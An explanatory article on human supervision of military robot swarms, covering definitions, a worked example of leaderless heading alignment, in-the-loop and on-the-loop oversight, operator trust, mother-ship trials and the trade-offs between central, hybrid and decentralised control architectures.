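# Human supervision of military robot swarms: central command, self-organisation and trust in the group

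## What a robot swarm is, and what it means to supervise and trust one

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another on a shared task and that people direct as a group. The robots may be aircraft, ground vehicles, boats or a mixture. People usually compare swarms to ant colonies and bird flocks, where individuals react only to what is nearby and together produce complicated behaviour without a leader.

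The operator is the person who directs and supervises the swarm during a mission. Nobody can steer a hundred aircraft at once, and *Swarm Robotics*, a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, calls direct control of single members both impossible and counterproductive, since a swarm is useful because its members settle spacing, routes and the division of work among themselves. The operator instead gives the group an area to search or a boundary to guard, watches it, and judges whether to leave it alone. Because the operator cannot check every machine, that judgement depends largely on trust.

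In exchange, armed forces hope above all for numbers. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, points out that European militaries spent decades buying quality over quantity, until unit costs rose so high that most can field only a few of each complex weapon. Cheap swarm members would let them field large numbers again, and Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, lists resilient swarms of low-cost systems among the British Ministry of Defence's aims. Cheap members would also need fewer people, whereas a single Predator drone can take up to 168 people to keep in the air for 24 hours, a figure cited by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli. Losses matter less, because other members can take over a destroyed member's work. A swarm whose members decide locally also needs less radio contact with its operator, so jamming the link does not necessarily stop it. But these features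 also make swarms harder to supervise, because local decisions make the group less predictable and cheap members carry poorer sensors and less computing power (Verbruggen, 2019).

### Swarms and things that look like them

Verbruggen defines a swarm by the communication and coordination within it, and suggests the term "proto-swarms" for attacks that use many systems without these. If fifty pilots fly fifty drones at the same target, they may overwhelm a defence just as a swarm would, but the drones are not a swarm by this definition because they don't communicate or coordinate with one another.

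A drone light show is easier to mistake for a swarm, because one person runs it. For the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, Intel (2018) announced a record flight of 1,218 drones under one pilot, which drew sports figures and the Olympic rings. Intel had recorded the flight beforehand, and its designers had programmed the animations in advance. According to the legal news site JD Supra, each drone communicated with a central computer and not with the other drones, and the computer assigned roles by battery level and GPS signal strength. The drones formed shapes roughly as pixels do, without adjusting to one another. Some shows come closer to being swarms. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention a Chinese display of 1,108 drones in which a drone that fell out of step reportedly landed itself. Even then, the drone was reacting to its own failure, rather than the others adjusting to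 it.

Small teams of sophisticated vehicles are the hardest to tell apart from swarms. In a team, each vehicle has the shared plan and a model of its own role in it, like basketball players running a play. Swarm members don't need this picture of the whole, because simple interactions among them produce the group's behaviour. Some of the experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed found this distinction unhelpful, and an outside observer who does not know the algorithms often cannot draw it. It still matters to an operator, who can read a team's plan before take-off, because a swarm may have no plan for the group as a whole.

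Definitions of "swarm" conflict on more than borderline cases, differing over size and, more sharply, over control. Some experts accept two machines and others want at least forty, while the *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, starts at three. *Designing robot swarms* (Garzón Ramos and Hauert, 2024) describes the whole field as the design of self-organised groups, and many roboticists don't call a group with a central planner a swarm. A commentary in the defence-policy outlet War on the Rocks is stricter still, excluding leader-follower teams and a hundred drones controlled by one person, and reports no evidence of true drone swarming anywhere. By contrast, *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), counts any three or more unmanned platforms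 that coordinate under a unified command as a swarm, and recommends that a central node command them.

Loose definitions can include too much. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) observes that one common definition, a multi-agent system that cooperates on a group task, would count a basketball team as a swarm. *Defining the Swarm*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power centre, says swarms are hard to define because the features that matter for one purpose may be irrelevant for another. For understanding supervision, a broad definition seems better, because one that excludes central control would leave out the arrangements in which an operator may be able to do the most.

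### Order without a leader

Self-organisation is group order that arises from members reacting to their neighbours and surroundings, with no central controller. The standard small example concerns direction of travel and comes from a 1995 physics paper by Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*. Every member moves at the same speed. At each time step it replaces its heading with the average of its own heading and those of its neighbours, meaning all members within a fixed distance. If member $i$ has heading $\theta_i$ and $n_i$ neighbours at time $t$, then, leaving out random errors,

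$$\theta_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{1+n_i(t)}\Big(\theta_i(t)+\sum_{j}\theta_j(t)\Big)$$

where the sum runs over those neighbours.

For example, three members might be in a loose line. A and C are too far apart to detect each other, but B, in the middle, is a neighbour of both. They start on headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees respectively, and for simplicity the same pairs stay in range throughout. At the first step, A averages 0 and 30 and turns to 15, B averages all three and turns to 40, and C averages 30 and 90 and turns to 60.

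| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 30° | 90° |
| 1 | 15° | 40° | 60° |
| 2 | 27.5° | 38.3° | 50° |
| 3 | 32.9° | 38.6° | 44.2° |

The gap between A and C halves at every step, and all three settle on about 38.6 degrees. No member started on that heading, and no instruction contains it. It differs from the plain average of the starting headings, which is 40, because B has more neighbours than the other two and so its starting heading counts for more (the weights are 2, 3 and 2). To predict where even this tiny group will go, an operator would need to know every starting heading and which members can detect which others.

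A fourth member, D, on a heading of 200 degrees and out of range of the rest, has no neighbours, so it averages only its own heading and stays at 200 degrees indefinitely. *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules* (Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse, 2003) shows that members' headings are certain to converge, even if the members are never all linked at once, provided that time divides into successive stretches of limited length and the links within each stretch, taken together, connect everyone. For example, if B were in range of A only on odd steps and of C only on even ones, the three would still come to agree.

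The same paper covers a group in which one member never changes its heading. The others converge on that heading, again provided the links recur often enough. In the example, if A stays at 0 degrees, B and C both turn towards it, but C takes fifteen steps to get within five degrees.

Real machines also make errors. Vicsek and colleagues simulated 300 particles and added a random error to every turn. When the particles were close together and the errors were at most about 3 degrees, they all ended up moving in the same direction. With equally small errors but 25 times the area, they split into groups moving in different directions. When they were fairly close together but the errors were as large as about 57 degrees, they moved mostly at random. The averaging rule was the same in all three runs. The model is far simpler than any aircraft, and its numbers should not be applied to real drones,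 but it shows that a change in spacing or sensor quality can produce a different kind of group behaviour.

A shared heading that arises in this way is an emergent behaviour, meaning a behaviour of the whole group that is not written into any member's rules. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) distinguishes emergent behaviour from collective behaviour, a wider term that also covers patterns produced by a central controller or an explicit script. For example, the Olympic rings that Intel's drones drew were collective behaviour but not emergent behaviour.

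### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system cannot proceed without a human decision, and on the loop when the system can act without one but the person supervises and can change what it does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The two roles can look almost identical on a screen. Suppose one swarm attacks only if the operator approves, and another attacks unless the operator objects within ten seconds. If the operator looks away for those ten seconds, only the second swarm attacks.

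The labels apply to individual decisions, so more than one can apply to the same machine. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car changes lanes only after the driver confirms, chooses a route that the driver may override, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for the driver to intervene. A swarm could likewise control its own spacing but need human permission for every strike.

Following Baum and Laux, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich divide on-the-loop supervision of swarms by when it happens. In synchronous supervision, the operator watches in real time and can intervene at once, for instance by calling a search swarm back from a village. In asynchronous supervision, someone reviews the logs afterwards and changes the settings for later flights. In anticipatory supervision, a person sets limits before the system begins to decide, such as a boundary that no member may cross. The emergency brake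 allows only anticipatory supervision, in which a person adjusts its sensitivity beforehand.

The difference between real-time and after-the-fact supervision depends more on whether a correction can arrive before the decision takes effect than on how long the delay is. A late correction to a mapping flight may require no more than a second flight, but a correction made after a strike can only improve the next strike.

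Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich think few of these roles remain possible when a swarm has no central controller. They consider synchronous supervision a poor fit for such swarms and an in-the-loop role virtually impossible, because operators can hardly follow the emergent behaviour of many members in real time, let alone influence it. That leaves only review afterwards and limits set beforehand.

This looks too strong as a general claim. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm in which a human operator picks the target and authorises the swarm as a whole to engage, and the members then decide among themselves which will attack. The authorisation is a gate, even though nobody assigns the individual attackers. The DLR argument is more convincing for the constant small adjustments below that level, which no person could approve one by one. Much depends on the control architecture, which determines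 where decisions happen and how orders and information travel in the group.

A supervisor in the right position also needs information, competence and authority to make use of it, as Baum and Laux stress. Whether such supervision amounts to meaningful human control over a weapon is a further, contested question.

### Trust, and whether the swarm deserves it

An operator on the loop may go most of a mission without intervening, which is sensible only if the swarm can be relied on. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when it could fail in a way that matters. Trustworthiness is how far the system merits that dependence for a stated task and setting. A swarm might be trustworthy for mapping open farmland but not for finding people in a burning town. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness.

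The vocabulary of trust comes largely from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that swarm researchers have since taken up. Its examples include both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a malfunctioning navigation system alone for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Operators may trust a system and still not use it because they lack the time to engage it, so how often an operator steps in is a poor measure of trust by itself.

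Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people can base their trust in automation. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable, predictable and capable it has been. Process is how the system works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and make sense to the operator. Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether they intended it for the present use. With a single survey drone, an operator might know that it has landed safely two hundred times, understand how it holds its altitude, and know that its makers meant it for open ground. Trust tends to be sturdier when it rests on several of these bases rather than one.

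Each basis is harder to judge for a group. A swarm earns its performance record with a certain number of members at a certain spacing, so after heavy losses the old record may describe a rather different system. Process is harder to judge because an operator can understand the averaging rule perfectly and still not know where the group will end up. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how individual rules relate to group behaviour, and Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, cite earlier evidence that people struggle to perceive and understand what swarms do. Purpose may be the hardest of the three to judge, because designers write rules for members and the group can then do something that no designer had in mind. Hamdan and colleagues add that people may have difficulty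 ascribing intentions to any automation, let alone to a swarm, and they want experiments that vary why members fail. Rough terrain could disable the same share of a swarm as an enemy who has corrupted the algorithms, but the corruption gives the operator far more reason to doubt the members that still seem to work.

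## From a controlling mother ship to a group with no leader

A mother ship is a larger vehicle that carries, connects or commands smaller ones. A carrier brings the members of the group close to where they will work and releases them. A relay passes radio messages between the operator and the members. A decision-maker works out what each member should do and sends it instructions. Only the last of these roles makes the group centrally commanded. If a cargo aircraft drops a hundred self-organising drones and flies home, the drones have no leader.

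The effect of losing a vehicle also depends on its job. A swarm that loses its carrier after release may lose only its way home. Losing a relay cuts off the operator, though the members can carry on with whatever they can decide for themselves. If a decision-maker is lost, members that only follow instructions stop receiving them.

### Mother ships on trial

In August 2014 the US Navy tested a group of small boats on the James River in Virginia. According to the Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014), as many as 13 boats, under autonomous or remote control, escorted a larger ship and then swarmed around a simulated enemy. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reported that one sailor oversaw all 13 and that the larger ship was a crewed control ship. When a tester drove a suspicious craft towards it, the sailor ordered the five most autonomous boats to stop the craft while the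 other eight stayed with the ship. The five shared sensor data, planned their own routes as they went, kept clear of civilian traffic, and arrived together to block the craft.

The central decision-maker here was a person, who decided only which craft to stop and which boats to send. The boats worked out the rest. The U.S. Navy reported that by a follow-up trial in 2016 the boats could also collaborate on dividing up tasks, which gave them more of the decision-making. The Office of Naval Research stated that a supervising sailor would have to initiate any weapons fire, but its spokesman told Breaking Defense that the 2014 trial had not studied how this would work under rules of engagement.

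In a 2026 test by the American company Shield AI, the mother ship was mainly a relay. The company flew its V-BAT, a drone that takes off and lands vertically, with several Hornets, faster strike drones made by the European firm Destinus. According to Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind*, the V-BAT served as a scout and airborne radio relay. The company's Hivemind software coordinated timing and formation so that the Hornets could approach targets from several directions at once. The operator defined the targets and decided whether to engage them. When the V-BAT sent a Hornet a new target location, the Hornet replanned its own low-altitude route.

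Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* also describes the V-BAT as a relay between the ground station and the Hornets, but says it did no reconnaissance. This disagreement matters little for the question of command, because reporting a target is different from assigning an aircraft to it, and neither account describes the V-BAT assigning tasks. It is less clear where the coordination took place. Defence Blog describes a single AI coordinating all the aircraft, but the same product name could refer to one program acting as a central controller from one aircraft, or to copies running on every aircraft, which may have no central controller.

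A release from Shield AI (2026) describes this flight as the second of three phases. In the third, held in Segovia, Spain, a Hornet carried out its final attack manoeuvre on the operator's command. The company next plans to test coordinated strikes in Ukraine with a V-BAT and several Destinus Ruta cruise missiles.

Newer mother ships are mostly carriers so far. The Jiutian, a Chinese jet drone with a maximum take-off weight of about 16 tonnes, first flew in December 2025. In *China’s High-Flying Swarm Mothership Drone Has Flown*, TWZ expects it to carry swarms of smaller drones and possibly to relay signals. Grey Dynamics' *Jiu Tian* describes it as an uncrewed command node that would release and coordinate 100 drones, but a first flight is not evidence that it can do this. The Israeli company Steadicopter describes its Golden Eagle only as an uncrewed helicopter for carrying and releasing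 smaller drones. Jennings (2026), in *Steadicopter reveals Golden Eagle mothership UAV*, reported that the company showed it as a computer-generated image in May 2026.

### Where an order goes

Suppose an operator wants a hundred aircraft to search a stretch of coast. The operator can send the order through a central controller, through squad leaders or by broadcast to every aircraft. The aircraft can then coordinate by following instructions, by voting or auction, or by watching one another. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli treat how the order is sent and how the aircraft coordinate as separate design choices, so a swarm might receive its orders by broadcast and divide the work by auction.

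With a **central controller**, the order goes to one machine, which divides the coast into a hundred strips and sends each aircraft its own. The aircraft coordinate only through the controller. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, where the tower issues instructions and pilots carry out the manoeuvres. The operator can inspect and change the whole plan in one place. An aircraft that loses its link gets no new instructions, and if the controller fails, none of the aircraft get any.

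Designers can reduce this weakness by fixing in advance which member takes over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that the successor could be the member with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. Tail numbers don't change, so an operator can write down the line of succession before take-off. The highest aircraft may have a clearer radio path to the others, but the operator cannot know beforehand which one that will be. Under either rule, only members with the right equipment can take over, so a swarm with three such aircraft can lose two of them and still have a controller.

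A swarm that splits is harder to handle. If jamming separates aircraft 1 to 50 from aircraft 51 to 100, aircraft 1 goes on leading its half. The other half receives no signal from it and promotes aircraft 51. Both leaders have followed the rule, but the operator has two swarms that may both search the same strip. A successor also needs a current copy of the plan, including a record of any permissions the operator has withdrawn. Otherwise it could carry out an order that the operator thought was cancelled.

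**Squad leaders.** The operator, or a controller above the squads, gives ten leaders a tenth of the coast each, and each leader divides its part among its squad. The operator can predict which squad will search where, though not necessarily which aircraft, and can redirect one squad without disturbing the rest. If a leader fails, its squad needs a deputy or has to join another squad, but the other nine squads carry on. The drawback is an extra step for every order. An expert whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed thought the arrangement worked particularly well in small groups, since instructions take longer to spread through large ones.

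**Broadcast to all.** Every aircraft receives the same order to search the coast and decides for itself how to help. The swarm has no leader to lose, and the order takes effect quickly because no machine has to translate it into separate instructions for each aircraft. But the operator can predict only the aim, not which aircraft will do what. A new broadcast can override the old one, but any aircraft that don't receive a recall will go on searching. The result is more predictable if the order selects a behaviour that designers have already stored in every aircraft.

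**Voting or auction.** The members exchange messages until they agree. If one aircraft breaks down and leaves its strip unsearched, others bid for the strip by stating how many extra minutes the work would take. If the bids are 4, 6 and 9, the aircraft that bid 4 gets the job. If that aircraft then fails, the rest can hold another auction. But if the bid of 4 never reaches the aircraft that bid 6, both may set off for the same strip. An operator who knows the bidding rule still cannot name the winner in advance, because the bids depend on where each aircraft is at that moment. The practical way to override the result is to change how bids are calculated or to take the strip out of the auction.

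**Watching neighbours.** Swarm members don't need to send one another messages. They can react to what they see their neighbours doing, as birds in a flock do, or to changes others have made in the surroundings, as termites do when they build. In *Designing for Doctrine*, US Air Force engineer Enloe recommends the flocking rules that Craig Reynolds devised for simulated birds: avoid collisions, match the speed and direction of others, and stay close to the group. Enloe points out that a pilot told to fly in formation doesn't need a separate instruction not to hit the leader, and wants drones to have the same self-reliance.

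No single loss stops a swarm of this kind, but its members must at least be able to see one another. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli regard its behaviour as predictable only in limited circumstances. Jamming cannot disrupt members that carry no radio, but the operator cannot call them back either. Enloe wants the operator to be able to redirect them, which requires receivers that an enemy can jam. If the receivers were jammed, the members would still avoid one another and search, but without supervision.

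### A hundred members and their links

The number of radio links is a rough guide to how these arrangements behave. With 100 members and a separate central controller, there are 100 links. If every pair of members has a link, each member has 99 partners, and counting each pair once gives

$$\frac{100\times 99}{2}=4{,}950.$$

If each member instead links to six neighbours, the total is $100\times 6/2=300$. A real formation has slightly fewer links, because members at the edge have fewer neighbours. For example, a flat block of ten staggered rows of ten has 261.

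| Arrangement | Links | Links lost with an ordinary member | Links lost with the most important machine | Most steps between two members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | 100 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Controller and ten squads of ten | 100 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Every pair | 4,950 | 99 | 99 | 1 |
| Six neighbours each | 300 | 6 | 6 | 14 in the ten-by-ten block |

Delay depends on how the aircraft share the radio channel. Suppose a swarm has 100 aircraft, a message takes a hundredth of a second, and only one transmitter within range can send at a time. A central controller then needs one second to collect 100 reports and another to send 100 instructions. If every aircraft instead sends a separate message to every other, one round takes 9,900 messages and 99 seconds. If each aircraft broadcasts its report once, the round takes only 100 messages and one second, but every aircraft has to process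 99 reports, most of them about aircraft too far away to matter.

Members that talk only to their neighbours can transmit at the same time as others further off. Suppose they take turns in seven time slots, the fewest that keep any member from hearing two neighbours at once. Each step then takes at most 0.07 seconds, and a message crosses the block from corner to corner in about a second. At this size, neighbour links are no slower than a controller. With 10,000 members, the controller would need 200 seconds for a full round, while a message would cross a hundred-by-hundred block in about ten seconds. Better radios would shorten all these times, but the controller's round would still grow in proportion to the number of members.

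Jamming has the most effect where links meet. A jammer close to the central controller can drown out every report at once, although the members may still hear the controller's orders. With neighbour links, a jammer silences a patch of the swarm, and messages travel around it unless the patch stretches right across the swarm. An enemy could cut the ten-by-ten block in half by breaking only the 19 links between two middle rows, out of 261 in the whole block.

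Linking every pair in a swarm of 100 protects it against the loss of any one member, because the other 99 stay in full contact. Enloe objects that members designed around a constant flow of shared data may be unable to work without it, however many links supply it. A jammer that covers the whole area blocks all 4,950 links, just as it would block 100. The swarm's remaining abilities then depend on how much each member can decide alone.

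### The dispute over central control

Enloe's argument follows one that Scharre (2015) made for American defence planners in *Commanding the Swarm*. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then at the think tank Center for a New American Security, argued that detailed central plans can break down on a fast-changing battlefield even when communications are good. Local decisions let members react sooner and keep working when links fail. His example is the scattered airdrop of Allied paratroopers over Normandy in 1944, which wrecked the Allied plan but left the Germans facing small groups all around them that were very hard to counter.

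Comparing drones to the paratroopers is generous, because each paratrooper was a trained person who understood the purpose of the invasion, while a cheap drone may have nothing but its rules to go on. Scharre partly allows for this by making the choice of architecture depend on how capable the members are for the task, how much planners know beforehand, how fast conditions change, how good the links are and how bad a failure would be. Scharre also acknowledges that a leaderless swarm may need several rounds of interaction to find a good solution, when a central planner could reach an adequate one sooner, and that the swarm's specific actions may be hard to predict.

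Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich give those drawbacks more weight because they consider missions in which failure could kill people. A central node receives reports from the whole swarm, so it can avoid choices that suit one member but harm the mission. Engineers can also design it to reach the same decision from the same inputs, which makes a mission easier to plan and to reconstruct afterwards. If something goes wrong, it is clearer who or what made the decision. They rate the options as follows, where "human integration" means how easily human command fits into the system.

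| Architecture | Predictability | Human integration | Efficiency | Adaptability | Fault tolerance | Communication robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | High | High | High | High | Medium* | Medium* |
| Decentralised | Low | Low | Medium | Low | High | High |
| Hybrid | Medium | Low | High | High | High | High |

*With backup command nodes and mesh networks, in which messages can take several paths.

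These ratings do not support the claim in the paper's summary that central control with such additions outperforms the alternatives on every measure. Central control alone rates highest on predictability and human integration, but it ties with hybrids on efficiency and adaptability and comes last on fault tolerance and communication robustness, even with the backups. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also present these qualitative ratings as the general trend of earlier comparisons and case studies, not as measurements, and give no weighting for how much predictability should count against, say, surviving a jammer.

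The comparison is also uneven, because Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich give the central design extra equipment but give the decentralised one no matching help, such as a better display for its operator. Besides spare command nodes and mesh networks, they suggest distributing decision-making authority and letting members decide for themselves within broad commands, which changes the central design itself. A swarm with all of these additions is close to what they call a hybrid in their own table. Their summary is less careful than their discussion of the table, where they present the choice as one between central control, which is easier to oversee, and hybrid control, which is more resilient.

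A separate comparison of drone swarms in Europhysics News (2026) also rates central control as more predictable and better at optimising the swarm as a whole. However, it rates central control as slower to adapt to local changes, because the centre has to plan again, whereas Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich rate decentralised control low on adaptability. Both ratings can be right because they refer to different kinds of change. An aircraft that meets an unexpected obstacle reacts fastest if it can decide alone, but a central controller can give the whole swarm a new mission faster, since nobody has to work out which local rules would produce it. According to the Europhysics News comparison, decentralised drones also need more computing and sensing on board and therefore cost more each, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that such swarms will consist of very cheap machines.

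Experiments that compare the architectures directly are more informative than ratings, though they cover narrow tasks. *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,000 trials in which small ground robots had to visit every part of a four-metre-square arena. In the decentralised versions, the robots wandered at random, with or without hovering drones that signalled them to leave crowded areas. In the centralised versions, one drone that could see the whole arena directed the robots, either in formation or along pre-planned paths. In a hybrid version, three drones with limited views formed a temporary hierarchy and led the formation together.

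With eight ground robots, the central and hybrid versions covered 99.9 to 100 per cent of the arena on average. The decentralised ones covered about 92 per cent and took roughly twice as long. When the researchers disabled four of the eight robots partway through, the decentralised versions finished with about 80 per cent coverage and the others with about 60. However, the decentralised runs lasted up to three times as long, and at equal times the central versions did as well or better, so the higher final coverage doesn't clearly show the expected advantage of having no leader. With six robots disabled, all five methods performed about the same.

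The trials count against the idea that decentralised groups always cope better with losses, but they do not establish whether central control or self-organisation is better for military swarms. The researchers never disabled a supervising drone or tested communication bottlenecks, the failures that most worry critics of central control. Random wandering is also a weak example of self-organisation. Jamshidpey and colleagues cite an earlier method that reached 99.7 per cent coverage by having robots park as temporary beacons to guide others. However, the central versions could not replan after losing robots, and the researchers expect that they would have done much better with replanning.

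### Mixing central and local control

Most practical proposals combine central command with self-organisation. Scharre suggests that members could coordinate their immediate movements by reacting to one another, while central software assigns tasks to squads and people make the strategic decisions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli likewise conclude that no single architecture is best for all four of predictability, human influence, speed and resilience.

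A hybrid can also build its hierarchy during the mission. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which robots arrange themselves into a tree under one robot called the brain. They send reports up the tree and give up part of their autonomy to the brain, which can redefine the hierarchy as the task changes. Any robot, including the brain, can be replaced. Jamshidpey and colleagues, several of whom worked on the method, used it for their hybrid trials. They report that in other missions it coped with bottlenecks and delays in groups of more than 100 robots.

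More central control is not always better, even when nothing fails. Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, simulated three versions of a swarm of 25 robots watching for events in an area 100 metres square. In the decentralised version, each robot that spotted an event went to it and reported to the operator. In the hierarchical version, robots formed trees around busy places, and only the robot at the root of each tree reported, combining what its followers had seen. In the hybrid version, a robot started a tree only if it could see a set number of events or more, and otherwise acted alone.

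| Version | Median wait before a robot observed an event | Median messages to the operator per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 42.1 seconds | 9.9 |
| Hierarchical | 34.0 seconds | 4.5 |
| Hybrid | 26.4 seconds | 3.9 |

The hierarchical robots often committed too early and built trees in the wrong places. The hybrid robots waited for better evidence, so they built fewer trees in more useful places. This result seems to conflict with the low mark that Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich give hybrids for human integration, but it does not refute it, because no person took part in the simulation. Fewer messages would give an operator less to read, but might not help the operator understand more. The hybrid's advantage also depended on the threshold. Three or four events worked best, while higher thresholds made the robots behave more like the decentralised version.

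### When the link fails

A swarm may also have to change its architecture when it loses bandwidth. Scharre's ideal swarm uses bandwidth when it is available and switches to local decisions when it is not, and Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich recommend local autonomy as a fallback for the same reason. Other systems have simpler fallbacks. In the 2014 trial, any boat that lost contact with its controllers would have stopped dead in the water. This was sensible on a river with civilian traffic, but Breaking Defense pointed out that it would not work in a war, where an enemy could halt the boats by jamming them. According to Defence Blog, a Hornet out of contact might return home, follow its pre-loaded mission or lose the ability to respond to new information. In the hybrid trials of Jamshidpey and colleagues, a ground robot that lost its supervisor went back to wandering at random, which kept it moving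 but made its path impossible to predict.

The effect on oversight depends on which links fail. If the members lose contact with one another but not with the operator, the operator can still reach each of them but has a hundred separate machines to manage. If they lose contact with the operator but not with one another, the swarm may keep working smoothly unsupervised. The operator's screen could then be misleading, because it may still show the last known positions and the last central plan after the members have agreed on a different plan.

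Losing the link to the operator also blocks attacks if a person in the loop must approve them. If the person is only on the loop, attacks can go ahead, and an enemy who jams the link removes any chance of an objection. A fallback that hands every decision to the swarm's members may give up more human control than the mission requires. Under Scharre's suggestion that a swarm use different models for different decisions, the members could take over navigation and search when the link fails, while any use of force would still wait for a person.

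When contact returns, the centre has to find out what the members did while out of contact before it can direct them again. If it reissues its old plan immediately, it may undo sensible local decisions or send aircraft to replace members that no longer exist.

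## How a human order changes what a swarm does

Even when an order reaches every member, the swarm must still work out how to follow it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe five kinds of order, which an operator can combine: a simple task, a statement of intent, a choice among stored behaviours, approval of a plan that the machines propose, and limits on area and time. These orders differ in how much the machines must work out for themselves, and therefore in how they go wrong.

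### Five kinds of order

In one of their sample tasks, an operator sends a swarm to area B to look for red things and form a protective boundary around any it finds. The members work out their routes, spacing and places on the boundary. But programmers must first define "red thing" and "protective boundary", and the swarm applies those definitions whether or not they fit. If the operator wants to protect a red fire engine and the definition covers any large red object, the swarm may surround an awning instead. If there are two fire engines 50 metres apart, the operator may not have considered whether the swarm should form one boundary or two. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought such orders were feasible for forming shapes, searching an area or patrolling a perimeter, but considered it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill".

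A statement of intent gives the desired result and leaves the method to the swarm. At a fire, the order might be to secure the perimeter and make a path for emergency vehicles. The members must decide where the perimeter runs and what to do if opening the path leaves a gap in it. They could also misinterpret "secure". The operator may only want to keep onlookers out, but a swarm that lets nothing cross in either direction would also obstruct people trying to escape. Supervisors therefore need to find out how the swarm has interpreted the order. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe conveying intent both from human to swarm and from swarm to human as particularly challenging.

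The operator can avoid much of this ambiguity by choosing a behaviour that every member already stores. The order "Patrol the perimeter" then activates that behaviour, and the members handle movement, obstacles and coordination. They are unlikely to misread the order, but the operator can misjudge what the behaviour will do in a particular place. A patrol pattern tuned for open fields might take members behind buildings, where they lose sight of one another.

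With plan approval, the machines propose a plan and a person decides whether to accept it. In Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, unmanned aircraft recommended actions to a human supervisor, who could approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more data. The aircraft might propose, for example, that two of them pass north of a radar while a third stays back to relay messages. The machines have to work out the whole plan, and the person is the one who may misread it. A supervisor may approve a route that looks sensible on the map without noticing that it depends on an hour-old report of where the radar is.

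An approve button alone therefore guarantees little control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which covers swarms in crisis management, argues that meaningful control depends on what operators can see, how the system shows uncertainty, whether operators can contest and override the system, and how their organisations judge their decisions. By that standard, the supervisor in the radar example would at least need to see how old the report was.

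CODE's manager does not consider it a swarm project. Its aircraft work as a team with a shared plan that the supervisor can approve, but they could also operate without approval. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Looming Swarm* (2019), they began a late-2018 test in Arizona by working with a mission commander, then completed the mission without live human direction when communications were degraded or denied.

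Limits on area and time specify the least about what the swarm should do. In 2016 the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, working with Naval Air Systems Command, released more than 100 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets over China Lake, California. Will Roper, who ran the office, told Air & Space Forces Magazine and other reporters that finding a test range had been a struggle because range staff asked for a flight plan for each drone. He had none because the drones would choose their own paths, so he replied, "I can draw a box and make sure they don't leave that box."

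Limiting a swarm to a set area resembles existing military practice. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that fighter pilots already search for targets within assigned boxes of airspace. A commander might order a swarm to stay inside an area marked by four map points, below 300 metres, until 14:30, and leave the drones to decide everything else. A drone with a faulty position estimate could leave the area without detecting that it had done so. The commander also needs to specify whether the drones should land, circle or fly home when the time limit expires.

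The size of a box can also affect how the swarm behaves inside it. A hundred drones in a box two kilometres square have an average density of 25 per square kilometre. If planners halve each side, the density rises to 100 per square kilometre, and every drone has more neighbours to react to. In simulations by Vicsek and colleagues, spacing alone could determine whether a group moved together or broke up, so a planner who shrinks a box for safety may also change how the swarm flies.

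### Steering a few members, or what attracts them

An operator can also direct a swarm by steering a few members and letting the rest follow. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, distinguishes leaders that the other members recognise from leaders that they do not. Each member copies a recognised leader's heading and passes it on with a marker that identifies it as the leader's. An unrecognised leader keeps to its own heading, and its neighbours average that heading with those of the other robots.

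Copying is much faster than averaging. In the earlier line of three members, C needed fifteen steps of averaging to come within five degrees of A's fixed heading. If B copied that heading and passed it on unchanged, C would have it in two. In Sycara's illustration, copying takes 20 rounds and averaging takes 4,000. But copying also passes on mistakes, which averaging tends to cancel. In the experiments that Sycara presents, swarms with recognised leaders spread out significantly more when there were errors. Recognised leaders convey the operator's intent more accurately, but the swarm adjusts better to local conditions when its leaders are unrecognised.

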